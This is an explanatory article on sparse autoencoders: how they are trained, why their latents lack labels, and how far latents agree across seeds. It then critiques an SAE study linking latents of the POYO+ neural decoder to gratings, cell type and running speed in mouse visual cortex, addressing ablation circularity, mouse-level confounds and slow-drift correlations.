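# Linking sparse autoencoder latents to stimuli and behaviour

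## What a sparse autoencoder learns and why its latents have no labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger system as a sum of a few units from a large learned set. The larger system may be a language model, an image model or recorded brain tissue. Researchers use SAEs because raw neural activity is hard to interpret, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things and the response to any one thing is often spread across many neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

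The hidden units of an SAE, called latents, tend to respond to narrower sets of inputs than neurons do. Training leaves each latent with a number but no label, so researchers must then find out which latents are associated with a property of the input and which with something the system does. The methods for doing this, and many of the ways they fail, follow from how an SAE works.

### Activity vectors and superposition

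The state of a layer of neurons at any moment is a list of numbers, one per neuron, called the activity vector. For a layer of 512 neurons, this vector is a point in a 512-dimensional space. Most SAE research assumes that a feature, a property of the data that the network represents (such as a text being in French), corresponds to a direction in this space. The activity vector is then roughly the sum of the directions of all the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength.

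A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more features than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that very small artificial networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a reading along one direction also picks up part of every overlapping feature that is present.

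A single dimension can store two features, but they interfere when both are present. Suppose feature A raises a stored number and feature B lowers it, so that the stored value is a − b. ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, gives the reading for A when applied to the stored value and the reading for B when applied to its negative. With A alone at strength 1.0, the readings are correct, at 1.0 for A and 0 for B. With A at 1.0 and B at 0.8, the stored value is 0.2, so the readings are 0.2 for A and 0 for B. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, use these numbers to show how an SAE can shrink a feature or lose it.

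Features interfere less when they are rare. If A and B each occur independently on 5% of inputs, they occur together on only 0.25%. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes the limiting case: as the two features become sparser, the ReLU reader recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear reader leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained. Superposition therefore suits features that are usually absent, and recovering them takes a nonlinear step. An SAE is designed to have both sparse latents and a nonlinear encoder. Large trained networks are widely thought to use superposition, but how far they do is not established.

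### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder multiplies the activity vector x by a matrix E, adds a constant to each result, and applies ReLU. The outcome is one number per latent, the latent's activation, and most of these numbers are zero. The decoder multiplies the activations by a second matrix D and adds constants of its own to produce a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

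x̂ = Dz + c

Each column of D belongs to one latent and is its decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training adjusts E, D, b and c over many activity vectors to lower a loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The squared distance between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. The remaining term, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation of the latents and so pushes most of them to zero on any given input. The constant λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy.

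The L1 penalty acts on the size of an activation as well as its presence, so it pulls correct activations below their proper values. TopK SAEs avoid this by keeping only the k largest values and setting the rest to zero. This fixes sparsity in advance, so the loss is just the reconstruction error (*Thinking vs. NoThinking*, 2026). *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied the TopK design to GPT-4. Common variants are BatchTopK, which applies the limit across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent. All of them can leave dead latents, which practically never activate. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* counts a latent as dead after 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) without an activation.

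Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activity vectors from one layer of 512 neurons. They studied most closely a version with 4,096 latents, eight times the number of neurons. Such a code can still be compact for each input because few latents are active at once. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) turned 768-number activity vectors from the language model Pythia-160M into 4,096 latents, of which 40 could be active on any input. Storing the original 768 numbers at 16 bits each takes 12,288 bits. Storing 40 activations at the same precision, each with a 12-bit number identifying its latent, takes 1,120 bits. However, the dictionary needed to decode them is large, and the reconstruction is imperfect.

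### Why nothing in training supplies a label

Every quantity in the loss comes from the activity vector or the SAE. If the activity comes from a model reading product reviews, the loss contains no star ratings. If it comes from a mouse watching moving stripes, the loss contains neither the angle of the stripes nor the mouse's running speed. A latent may track one of these variables, but only because doing so helped the SAE reconstruct the activity with few active latents.

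The loss also doesn't depend on what the activity does later in the network. Bricken and colleagues point out that a latent's downstream effects can therefore serve as an independent check on what the latent means. Labels can serve as a check too, since training didn't use them either.

Even the numbering of the latents is arbitrary, as an SAE with two latents shows. Suppose the activity vector has two entries. The first grows with vertical stripes in an image and the second with horizontal ones. Latent 1 subtracts 1 from the first entry and has the decoder direction (1, 0). Latent 2 subtracts 0.5 from the second entry and has the decoder direction (0, 1). For the input (3, 2), the activations are 2 and 1.5, and the reconstruction is (2, 1.5). The squared error is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.35, so the loss is 1.60.

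If we swap the two latents, moving each one's encoder weights, constant and decoder direction with it, latent 1 becomes the one for horizontal stripes. The activations are now 1.5 and 2, the reconstruction is 1.5 × (0, 1) + 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 1.5), and the loss is still 1.60. The swap leaves the loss unchanged for every other input too, so nothing in training favours one order over the other. With m latents there are m! (1 × 2 × … × m) equivalent orderings, and which one training produces depends on the random starting weights.

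A latent's scale can also be arbitrary, because doubling its decoder direction while halving its activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Paulo and Belrose (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that standard training fixes the scale by holding every decoder direction at length one. This constraint does not fix the order of the latents.

### When sparse coding recovers the true features

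If every SAE found the same latents in a different order, arbitrary numbering would be a minor problem, because a researcher could match the latents once and carry the labels over. Mathematicians working on sparse coding, or dictionary learning, studied whether this happens before anyone applied SAEs to language models.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the dictionary learned from sparse data can be unique. The proof assumes that each data vector is an exact sum of at most k feature directions, that no two different combinations of k or fewer features produce the same vector (the spark condition), and that the data cover enough different combinations. Under these assumptions, any other dictionary that reconstructs all the data exactly, with at most k active units per vector, has the same directions and activations,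 up to order and scale.

The case k = 1, where only one feature is present at a time, shows why. All the data then lie on lines through the origin, one per feature. To rebuild each point from a single unit, the dictionary must place a direction on every line, which uses up all its directions. For larger k, the data lie on planes or higher-dimensional subspaces, and the features are where these subspaces intersect.

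Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, extended the result to dictionaries of other sizes. If the features occur in sufficiently rich combinations, a smaller dictionary that describes every input exactly must use at least twice as many units as the true one for some inputs. No exact dictionary of any size can always use fewer units per input than the true one.

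Real SAEs do not meet these conditions, because they leave some reconstruction error and their training is not guaranteed to find the best solution. In Hillar and Sommer's main theorem, the number of examples that suffices is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k features out of m. For 40 active latents out of 4,096, that number of examples has almost 200 digits, though fewer may well be enough. Cui and colleagues conclude that the SAE itself faces a stricter condition, since its simple encoder can in general recover every feature only when features are so rare that two almost never occur together.

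Artificial data can test whether an SAE finds the true features, because those features are known. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave four kinds of SAE the right number of latents and the right sparsity. When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while a BatchTopK SAE closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were common and most were rare, as in real text, all four SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the more common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the latents are the true features.

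Peng and colleagues expect this pattern and interpret it more optimistically. Their theory predicts that an SAE too small to hold every feature still recovers the most common ones, and that larger SAEs keep these and add rarer ones. They trained SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the decoder directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE. Earlier work had instead stressed that broad latents tend to split into narrow ones as SAEs grow.

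### How far different random seeds agree

For a real network nobody has the list of true features, but anyone can train the same SAE twice and compare. The random seed is the number that fixes the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose varied only the seed and kept the model, the data and the order of the data the same. They then paired off the latents of two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. They did this once for encoder weights and once for decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities reached 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

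By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of them. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When nine SAEs were trained on the smaller model with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Agreement fell as the SAEs grew or as more latents could be active, and it rose with longer training.

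A latent without a similar partner in another SAE can still look meaningful. In one SAE, Paulo and Belrose found a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well (0.87 out of 1). Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to characters inside longer, often foreign words.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that consistency is achievable. They report a mean cosine similarity of 0.80 between the matched directions of TopK SAEs on language-model activity. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because a mean of 0.80 could come from many near-perfect matches and a sizeable group of poor ones. The papers do disagree about the choice of design. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty did,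 whereas Song and colleagues found, on small artificial data, that TopK came much closer to the true features (0.97 against 0.63).

Two SAEs can also have similar directions but activate different latents. Nelson and colleagues compared TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M whose matched directions had a mean similarity of 0.81. On the same inputs, the sets of active latents overlapped by only 40% (latents active in both SAEs, divided by latents active in either). They also proved that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can have the same decoder directions and reconstruct equally well, yet activate different latents. This is the more worrying finding for linking latents to external variables, because those links depend on activations.

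Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, changing only the seed. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, perhaps partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. Few latents were near the average. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable latents fired less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones) and mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments. Removing them damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable latents, even when four times as many unstable ones were removed. Yet together the unstable latents spanned much the same region of activity space in each run, so the runs seem to describe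 the same region using different directions.

The latents an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on the model Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents strictly matched the reference at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with the smaller amounts of data. A link between a latent and a variable is therefore a finding about one trained SAE until someone has looked for it in another.

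### Three ways to link a latent to a variable

The external variables fall into two groups. A stimulus variable describes the input, such as the angle of a grating, the topic of a text or whether a picture contains a dog. A behavioural variable describes what an animal, person or model does, such as running speed, a click on a headline or a harmful answer.

Association is the simplest kind of link. The researcher records a latent's activations on many inputs and measures whether they correlate with the stimulus or behaviour. A latent found this way is only a candidate, because a confound may explain the correlation. For example, a latent that fires on French text may be responding to accented letters, in which case it would also fire on Portuguese.

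A probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts an external variable from internal activity, using all the neurons, many latents or a single one. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the system uses it, which is why Shi and colleagues place probes near the bottom of their scale of claims about features.

A written explanation starts from the latent instead of the variable. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*. Researchers collect the inputs on which the latent is active and ask a language model for a common label. The label is a guess, and the usual test is whether it predicts the latent's activity on new inputs. High scores should be interpreted with care, because Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with some of their weights frozen at random values score nearly as well.

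In an intervention, the researcher changes a latent and measures how the output changes. Ablation sets the latent's activation to zero or to its average. Steering adds a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the network's activity. In the version that Hussein and colleagues describe, the researcher raises or lowers the activation, runs the decoder and replaces the original activity with the reconstruction. This also discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so part of the change in behaviour may come from the replacement rather than from the change to the latent. Interventions support causal claims that association cannot, but they need a system that can be run again, so they cannot be done on a finished brain recording.

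### Measuring an association

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 inputs have some property. A latent fires on 40 inputs, 30 of which have the property. It therefore misses 20 inputs that have the property, fires on 10 that don't, and correctly stays silent on the other 940.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of the latent's firings that fall on the property | 30 / 40 | 0.75 |
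| Recall: share of inputs with the property on which the latent fires | 30 / 50 | 0.60 |
| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) | 0.67 |
| Enrichment: precision divided by the overall rate of the property | 0.75 / 0.05 | 15 |
| Correlation between firing and property, each scored 0 or 1 | (30 × 940 − 10 × 20) / √(40 × 960 × 50 × 950) | 0.66 |
| AUROC, counting only whether the latent fires | (30/50 + 940/950) / 2 | 0.79 |

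AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random input with the property has a higher activation than a random input without it, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5. Sparse latents rarely have a high AUROC. This latent does not fire on 40% of the inputs with the property, and these tie at zero with nearly all the inputs without it, so even a perfect ranking of the 40 firings would raise the AUROC only to 0.80. Accuracy is a worse guide, because this latent is right on 97% of inputs and a latent that never fired would be right on 95%.

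Several of these numbers depend on how common the property is in the test set. If the latent behaves the same way but the test set has 500 inputs with the property and 500 without, recall and AUROC stay the same, precision rises from 0.75 to 0.98, and enrichment falls from 15 to about 2.

Many papers report Cohen's d when the size of the activation matters or when the variable of interest splits inputs into two groups. Cohen's d is the difference between the two group means divided by the pooled standard deviation, which measures the typical spread within the groups. It can be misleading for sparse latents. If firing is scored as 1 and silence as 0, the group means in the example are 0.60 and 0.01. The standard formula gives the larger group more weight in the pooled standard deviation. That group is almost all zeros, so it has little spread, and d is about 4.0. If both groups are weighted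 equally, d is about 1.7.

Choosing among thousands of latents inflates all these measures. In an SAE with 16,384 latents, about 16 will pass a one-in-a-thousand significance test by chance. To avoid this inflation, researchers can score the latent on held-out data that they used neither to train the SAE nor to choose the latent. Peng and colleagues met the second condition when they looked for latents that track labelled properties, such as the country a city is in. They chose the latent and its firing threshold by F1 on one part of the labelled data and reported the F1 on the other.

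## Moving gratings and cell types in mouse visual cortex

Neuroscientists already know much of what neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex (V1) respond to, so V1 is a sensible place to try linking latents to a stimulus. Many V1 neurons fire most when stripes of one orientation move across the mouse's view, and a method that works should find latents that behave similarly. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) looked for such latents. They trained their SAE on the output of POYO+, a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) that uses recordings of a mouse's neurons to predict what the mouse saw and did. The latents therefore describe the decoder's activity directly and the brain's activity only indirectly.

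### The recordings and the decoder

The recordings come from the Allen Brain Observatory, a public survey of the mouse visual system. They were made with calcium imaging, in which a microscope films a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. The mice carry a gene for this protein. They are awake with their heads held still, on a disk that lets them run whenever they like, as de Vries, Siegle and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory*. Each mouse line produces the protein only in certain neurons, so the choice of line determines which cell type the microscope records. Freeman and colleagues concentrated on two lines, SST and VIP, which mark two kinds of inhibitory neuron.

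The stimulus was a drifting grating, a full-screen pattern of stripes that moves in one of eight directions, 45° apart, at one of five temporal frequencies (1, 2, 4, 8 or 15 cycles per second), giving 40 conditions. Each presentation lasts two seconds, and a session contains about 15 presentations of every condition in random order, or about 600 in all. The eight classes are directions of motion, although Freeman and colleagues call them orientations. Gratings at 0° and 180° have the same orientation but move in opposite directions.

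Azabou, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced POYO+ in *Multi-Session, Multi-Task Neural Decoding from Distinct Cell-Types and Brain Regions*. They trained it on more than 1,300 recording sessions and on 12 tasks at once, including the direction and frequency of gratings, running speed and pupil position. For each prediction, the network builds an output vector:

y = t + s + a

Here t is a learned vector for the task, s is a learned vector for the recording session, and a is what the network extracts from the neural activity. A separate linear layer for each task then converts y into an answer. For direction, the answer is eight scores, which a softmax function turns into probabilities. For running speed, it is a single number.

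In the version that Freeman and colleagues studied, y has 64 numbers. Their TopK SAE has 192 latents, three times as many, and the best variant kept 20 active at a time. After training the SAE, they placed it between y and the linear layers, so that those layers made every prediction from the reconstruction of y.

Decoding became only slightly worse. Accuracy fell from about 45% to just above 40% for both direction and frequency, where chance is 12.5% for direction and 20% for frequency. For running speed, the share of variance explained (R²) fell from about 0.57 to 0.52. The reconstruction had an R² of 0.885, so the SAE kept most of what the linear layers use. However, the SAE is not very sparse. With 20 of 192 latents active, the average latent is active on about 10% of vectors, compared with 1% for an SAE that uses 40 of 4,096 latents.

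### From activations to a map of the stimulus

To find out which gratings a latent goes with, Freeman and colleagues gave each latent an activation map, a grid with one cell for each of the 40 combinations of frequency f and direction d. They treat it as the latent's receptive field, much as a tuning curve describes a neuron. The map starts from this formula, in which n runs over trials and z(n) is the latent's activation on trial n:

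M(f, d) = Σₙ w(n) × P(f on trial n) × P(d on trial n)

w(n) = exp|z(n)| / Σₘ exp|z(m)|

The two probabilities are POYO+'s own predictions, and they determine how each trial's weight is spread over the grid. Trials with a larger activation get more weight.

The exponential has odd effects on a sparse latent. Suppose three trials have activations of 0, 1 and 3. Their exponentials are 1, 2.7 and 20.1, so their weights are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. The trial with zero activation still contributes, because exp(0) is 1, and the trial with an activation of 3 gets more than seven times the weight of the trial with an activation of 1, though its activation is only three times as large. A single trial with an activation of 10 would outweigh 599 trials with an activation of 3 combined.

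For a typical latent in this SAE, silent trials are the bigger problem. Activations on a given input sum to 25.7, or about 1.3 per active latent if 20 are active. If a latent is active at that level on 60 of 600 trials, those trials have a combined weight of 60 × 3.7 = 220, while the 540 silent trials have a weight of 540. About 71% of the latent's map would come from the silent trials.

Freeman and colleagues describe a further step that may reduce this problem. They take the trials on which the model gives some direction or frequency a probability above 0.5, average the absolute activations on them, and rescale the grid. Silent trials add nothing to a plain average. But the paper doesn't explain how this average combines with the exponential weights, which affects the resulting map. The definition is also incomplete because POYO+ builds separate output vectors for direction and frequency,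 so a latent has two activations on each trial, but the formula allows only one.

The confidence threshold also changes which recordings the maps describe. On sessions from mice that Azabou and colleagues held out of the main training, POYO+ identified the grating's direction on 63% of trials when the recorded neurons were excitatory and on 32% when they were inhibitory. A filter for confident trials will probably keep a far larger share of trials from excitatory recordings than from inhibitory ones, though the cell-type analysis concerns two inhibitory lines.

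Freeman and colleagues used these maps to compare the SAE's latents with the 64 original units of y. For each latent and unit, they calculated the share of the 40 cells in which it exceeded a threshold. The median share was 0.4 for the latents and 0.9 for the original units. One cluster of 14 latents responded only to gratings moving at 270°, and a cluster of 18 original units responded to nearly everything.

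The latents are clearly more selective, but 0.4 is still broad, at 16 of the 40 conditions. A latent that responded to a single direction at every frequency would cover five conditions, or 0.125, and one that responded to three neighbouring directions would cover 0.375. The comparison also favours the SAE somewhat, because TopK forces each latent to zero on most inputs but doesn't constrain the original units. Shuffling each latent's activations across trials and recomputing the maps would show how much of the difference comes from sparsity alone. An SAE with partly random weights would also be a useful comparison, since such SAEs scored well in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues.

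### Predicted gratings and shown gratings

The map relates a latent to the grating that POYO+ predicted, which differed from the grating on the screen in more than half of the trials. If the decoder tends to confuse 0° with 180°, the map will make that confusion look like a property of the latent.

The position of the SAE makes this worse, because nothing but a linear layer lies between the latents and the predictions. Write W for the linear layer that scores the eight directions and dᵢ for the decoder direction of latent i. The scores are then:

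scores = z₁Wd₁ + z₂Wd₂ + … + z₁₉₂Wd₁₉₂ + constant

Each latent multiplies a fixed list of eight numbers by its activation and adds the results to the eight scores. Suppose a latent adds 1 to the score for 0° per unit of activation and nothing to the other scores. If all eight scores were otherwise equal, an activation of 3 would raise the probability of 0° from 0.125 to 0.74. The latent's map will lean towards 0° whatever the mouse was looking at, because the latent raises the predicted probability of 0°. Such a map largely shows the weights of the linear layer.

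Freeman and colleagues then ablated the latents whose maps peaked at 0° by setting them to zero, and measured accuracy again using the gratings actually shown. Accuracy fell substantially for 0° gratings and barely changed for the other directions, and this held across 12 independently trained SAEs. The repetition is valuable because SAEs can differ strongly between random seeds.

The specific drop is weaker evidence than it appears, though. As an extreme example, suppose a decoder has no information about direction and picks one at random, so that it gets 12.5% of each direction right. Now add a latent that fires on a random 10% of trials and makes the decoder output 0° whenever it fires. Accuracy on 0° gratings rises to about 21%, because the decoder is always right on a tenth of them and right by chance on 12.5% of the rest. Accuracy on every other direction falls to about 11%. Ablating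 the latent then lowers accuracy at 0° by about 9 points and raises it at each other direction by about 1 point, although the latent carries no information about the stimulus.

The real latents cannot all be like this, since the decoder is right on more than 40% of trials with the SAE in place. Accuracy over all directions together would show whether a particular group of latents carries real information. Removing latents that do should lower this accuracy, but in the example it is 12.5% before and after the ablation. The ablation does show that the SAE separates the contributions to different answers well enough for a researcher to remove one and leave the others mostly intact.

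An ordinary tuning curve avoids the circularity. In *Organization of Neural Population Code in Mouse Visual System*, Esfahany, Siergiej and colleagues (2018) averaged each neuron's responses over the 15 presentations of each condition and called the condition with the largest average the neuron's preferred condition. The same calculation works for latents, because the Allen Institute publishes the stimulus shown at each moment. The gratings were shown in random order, so a slow change in the recording affects all 40 conditions about equally and is unlikely to look like tuning.

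### Cell type belongs to the mouse

POYO+ never receives the cell type as an input or a target, but its internal activity contains information about cell type. Azabou and colleagues averaged the activity of the encoder, an earlier stage of POYO+, over each session and trained a linear classifier to predict the mouse line from these averages. It was right 68% of the time across 13 lines. A classifier that used simple statistics of the neurons' activity, such as the mean firing rate and the intervals between events, reached 56%, which suggests that the lines differ in how their neurons fire.

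Freeman and colleagues asked whether single latents carry this information. They fitted a logistic regression to predict the mouse line from the 192 activations, and it did almost as well as one fitted to the original 64 numbers. They then zeroed the latents with reliably positive weights for SST. SST accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.56, and VIP accuracy did not change significantly. They take this to confirm that the latents capture SST-specific information.

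POYO+ does not output cell types, so the accuracy that fell is that of the logistic regression. The regression's SST score is a weighted sum of latent activations. Removing the latents with positive weights must lower that score, and some SST samples will then be assigned to another class. VIP accuracy has little reason to fall, because a lower SST score makes the regression less likely to mistake a VIP sample for SST. The ablation therefore tests the fitted classifier and cannot show that POYO+ uses cell type for anything. Fitting a new classifier after the ablation would at least show how much information about SST the other latents hold. Some clearly remains, and Freeman and colleagues attribute it to latents that mix SST with VIP.

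To show that POYO+ relies on SST-linked latents, one would ablate them and measure the effect on one of the model's outputs, such as the predicted direction or running speed, separately for SST and VIP recordings.

A more basic difficulty is that researchers typically record only one cell type in a single mouse, as Azabou and colleagues note. Esfahany and colleagues describe the same design. Thousands of samples from one session therefore share a cell-type label, along with everything else about that mouse and that day, including imaging depth, image quality and the animal's mood. Any latent that distinguishes one group of sessions from another can look like a latent for cell type.

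POYO+ makes sessions easy to distinguish, because the vector y contains the session vector s. An SAE trained on y receives s at every time step and can learn latents that encode it. Such a latent would be constant through a recording, as cell type is.

To guard against this, Freeman and colleagues divided the data into three folds, keeping each session within one fold. They trained the classifier on two folds and tested it on the third, so it cannot succeed by memorising sessions. They add that the scheme avoids leakage across animals, but that doesn't follow. The dataset has 456 sessions with drifting gratings and only 256 mice, so some mice must have contributed more than one session, and the same mouse can appear in both training and test data. How often this happens among the 144 gratings sessions in V1 depends on how many mice they came from. Keeping all of a mouse's sessions in the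 same fold would prevent this overlap.

The same question applies even more strongly to the 68% accuracy that Azabou and colleagues report. They split the session averages into training, validation and test sets but don't mention grouping them by mouse, although the dataset has about five sessions per animal. The comparison with simple firing statistics is still informative, but either figure could be lower for mice that the classifier wasn't trained on.

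Even splitting the data by mouse does not remove confounds shared by all mice of a line. De Vries and colleagues point out that the number of labelled neurons in the microscope's view ranges from about a dozen to about 400 across lines. A classifier could therefore separate some lines by the number of neurons recorded, without using their responses. This is a greater concern when comparing inhibitory with excitatory lines than when comparing SST with VIP, which both label relatively few cells. One could check this by trying to predict the line from the neuron count alone.

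Freeman and colleagues also tested a biological prediction. VIP neurons are thought to be more strongly tuned to direction than SST neurons and to be suppressed by many gratings, so they expected VIP-linked latents to have more negative weights, and larger ones, in a regression that predicts direction. They found this in all eight SAEs they compared. Testing a prediction from outside the SAE gives better evidence than another accuracy score. However, a negative weight only means that the latent's activity makes the regression less likely to predict a given direction. A latent that fires for only one direction is evidence against the other seven, so sharp tuning can produce many negative weights without any inhibition. All eight SAEs also use the same POYO+ model and the same mice, so while their agreement makes an unlucky seed an unlikely explanation, the result could still come from a peculiarity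 of the recordings.

### Counting samples instead of mice

Freeman and colleagues chose the SST-linked latents using a p-value from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. From N samples, they drew N at random with replacement, refitted the regression, and repeated this many times. A latent's p-value was the share of refits in which its weight had the opposite sign to its average weight, so a small p-value means that the sign hardly ever changed.

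This procedure treats each time point as independent evidence about cell type. Consider a latent that is unrelated to cell type but has a different average level in each mouse. If there are 10 SST mice and 10 VIP mice, with 600 samples from each mouse, and the latent has a standard deviation of 1 both between mice and within each mouse, the two group averages will typically differ by about 0.45 by chance. Each resample of the 12,000 time points contains the same 20 mice in almost the same proportions, so it almost reproduces this difference, and the bootstrap standard error is about 0.026. The chance difference is then 17 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of practically zero.

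Resampling whole mice would fix this. Repeatedly shuffling the cell-type labels among the mice and refitting the regression each time would also work, since it shows how large a weight the latent gets when the labels are meaningless. With 10 mice of each type, there are 184,756 ways to assign the labels, which is more than enough for this test.

The p-value also has a smaller flaw. Freeman and colleagues call it two-sided, but it counts only the refits on one side of zero. A latent whose sign flips in 4% of refits passes the threshold of 0.05, although its 95% confidence interval includes zero. Even if the samples were independent, about 10% of unrelated latents would pass, or roughly 19 of the 192 for each cell type, before any correction for the number of tests. The threshold is also unclear, since the main text gives 0.01 and the appendix gives 0.05.

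### Running speed and slow drift

Running speed seems easier to study than cell type because it changes within a session. But it often changes slowly, and slow signals can correlate strongly even when they are unrelated. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical demonstration from 2021 in which the neuroscientist Guido Meijer reported that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency.

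A mouse might sit still for the first half of an hour and run for most of the second, while the brain shifts slightly under the microscope and a latent's average activation creeps upwards. Running speed and activation will then correlate well, because each has one main trend and two trends must go either the same way or opposite ways. The equipment measures running speed 30 times a second, or 108,000 times in an hour, and a correlation of 0.5 across that many measurements would normally be beyond doubt. But if the signals take about ten minutes to change, the hour contains only around six independent observations, and a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, in either direction, would occur by chance about 30% of the time.

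Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, showed that standard methods can find a relation between unrelated signals that both drift slowly. He simulated 10 neurons with slowly drifting firing rates over 200 trials, and separately generated a running speed that drifted in the same way. A regression predicted the speed from the neurons almost perfectly, and the relation was significant under the usual test in all 1,000 simulations.

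Testing on held-out data doesn't solve the problem, since a drift that links two signals in one part of a session often continues into the next. When Harris held out random trials, prediction appeared to succeed in every simulation. It appeared to succeed in 92% of simulations when he held out continuous blocks of trials, and in 61% when he trained only on the past and predicted the future. Azabou and colleagues divide each session into training and test segments, so some of POYO+'s R² of 0.57 for running speed could come from shared drift. A good part of it is probably genuine, since running is known to change activity in the visual cortex, but we can't tell how much from the score alone.

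A fair test needs a null distribution, which is the range of results to expect from signals that drift as much as the real ones but are unrelated. Harris recommends generating this distribution from the experiment's own randomness where possible. The order of the gratings was random, so a researcher can draw a new random order, recompute the association between the latent and the gratings, and repeat this a thousand times. Harris calls each redrawn sequence a pseudosession. If the real order gives a stronger association than 99% of the pseudosessions, drift is not a plausible explanation. When the stimuli depend on what the animal did earlier, the redrawn sequences must take this into account. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) covers this case.

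The experimenter doesn't control when the mouse runs, so its running speed can't be redrawn at random, but recordings from other sessions can serve as realistic substitutes. In session permutation, the researcher sums the association between neural activity and running speed over all sessions, then pairs the neural activity from each session with the running speed from another and recalculates the sum. The swapped traces drift as real ones do but cannot have any moment-to-moment connection. Five sessions allow 120 pairings, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/120.

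Session permutation can test each SAE latent separately for a relation to running, because the latents of one SAE are the same in every session. Imaging usually records different neurons in different mice, so the same test on raw recordings can show only that the population as a whole relates to running.

However, POYO+ was trained on the running speeds of these same sessions and learned a separate vector for each session, so its output may match a session's real speed better than a swapped one simply because of training. When Harris tests whether a model can predict a behaviour, he refits the model to every substitute. For POYO+, this would mean at least relearning the session-specific parts with the swapped speeds. Harris also warns that using sessions from different subjects can mislead. If the mice that run more also have more recorded neurons, real pairings will match better than swapped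 ones even if running and neural activity are unrelated from moment to moment. Subtracting each session's average from both signals removes the simplest version of this problem.

With only one session, researchers can create a null distribution by shifting one signal in time. Harris compares the middle part of the behaviour with the neural activity at the same time and with neural activity up to 19 trials earlier or later. The link counts as significant only if it is stronger in the true alignment than in all 38 shifted ones. In his simulations, this test gave false positives less than 3% of the time and detected a real link with running speed in 89% of cases. It assumes that one of the signals is stationary, meaning it has no typical trend from the start of a session to the end. Many researchers instead shift the signal in a circle, moving the end of the recording to the beginning. This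 creates an artificial jump where the two ends meet, which makes the shifted data predict worse and the real alignment look better than it is. Circular shifting therefore gave many more false positives.

### Sparse models fitted directly to recordings

Several of the difficulties with Freeman and colleagues' study come from POYO+, which uses session vectors, is trained on the variables of interest and has a linear layer next to the SAE. *NLDisco*, by Pouget, Bhagat and Molas-Medina, does without such a model and trains a sparse encoder and decoder directly on the neural recordings. Their abstract, *A pipeline for interpretable neural latent discovery*, reports that the method recovered the known features of an artificial dataset. Because no decoder is trained to predict running speed, such training cannot explain a latent's link with running speed. The recordings still contain slow drift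 and differences between animals, however, so NLDisco needs the same null distributions.

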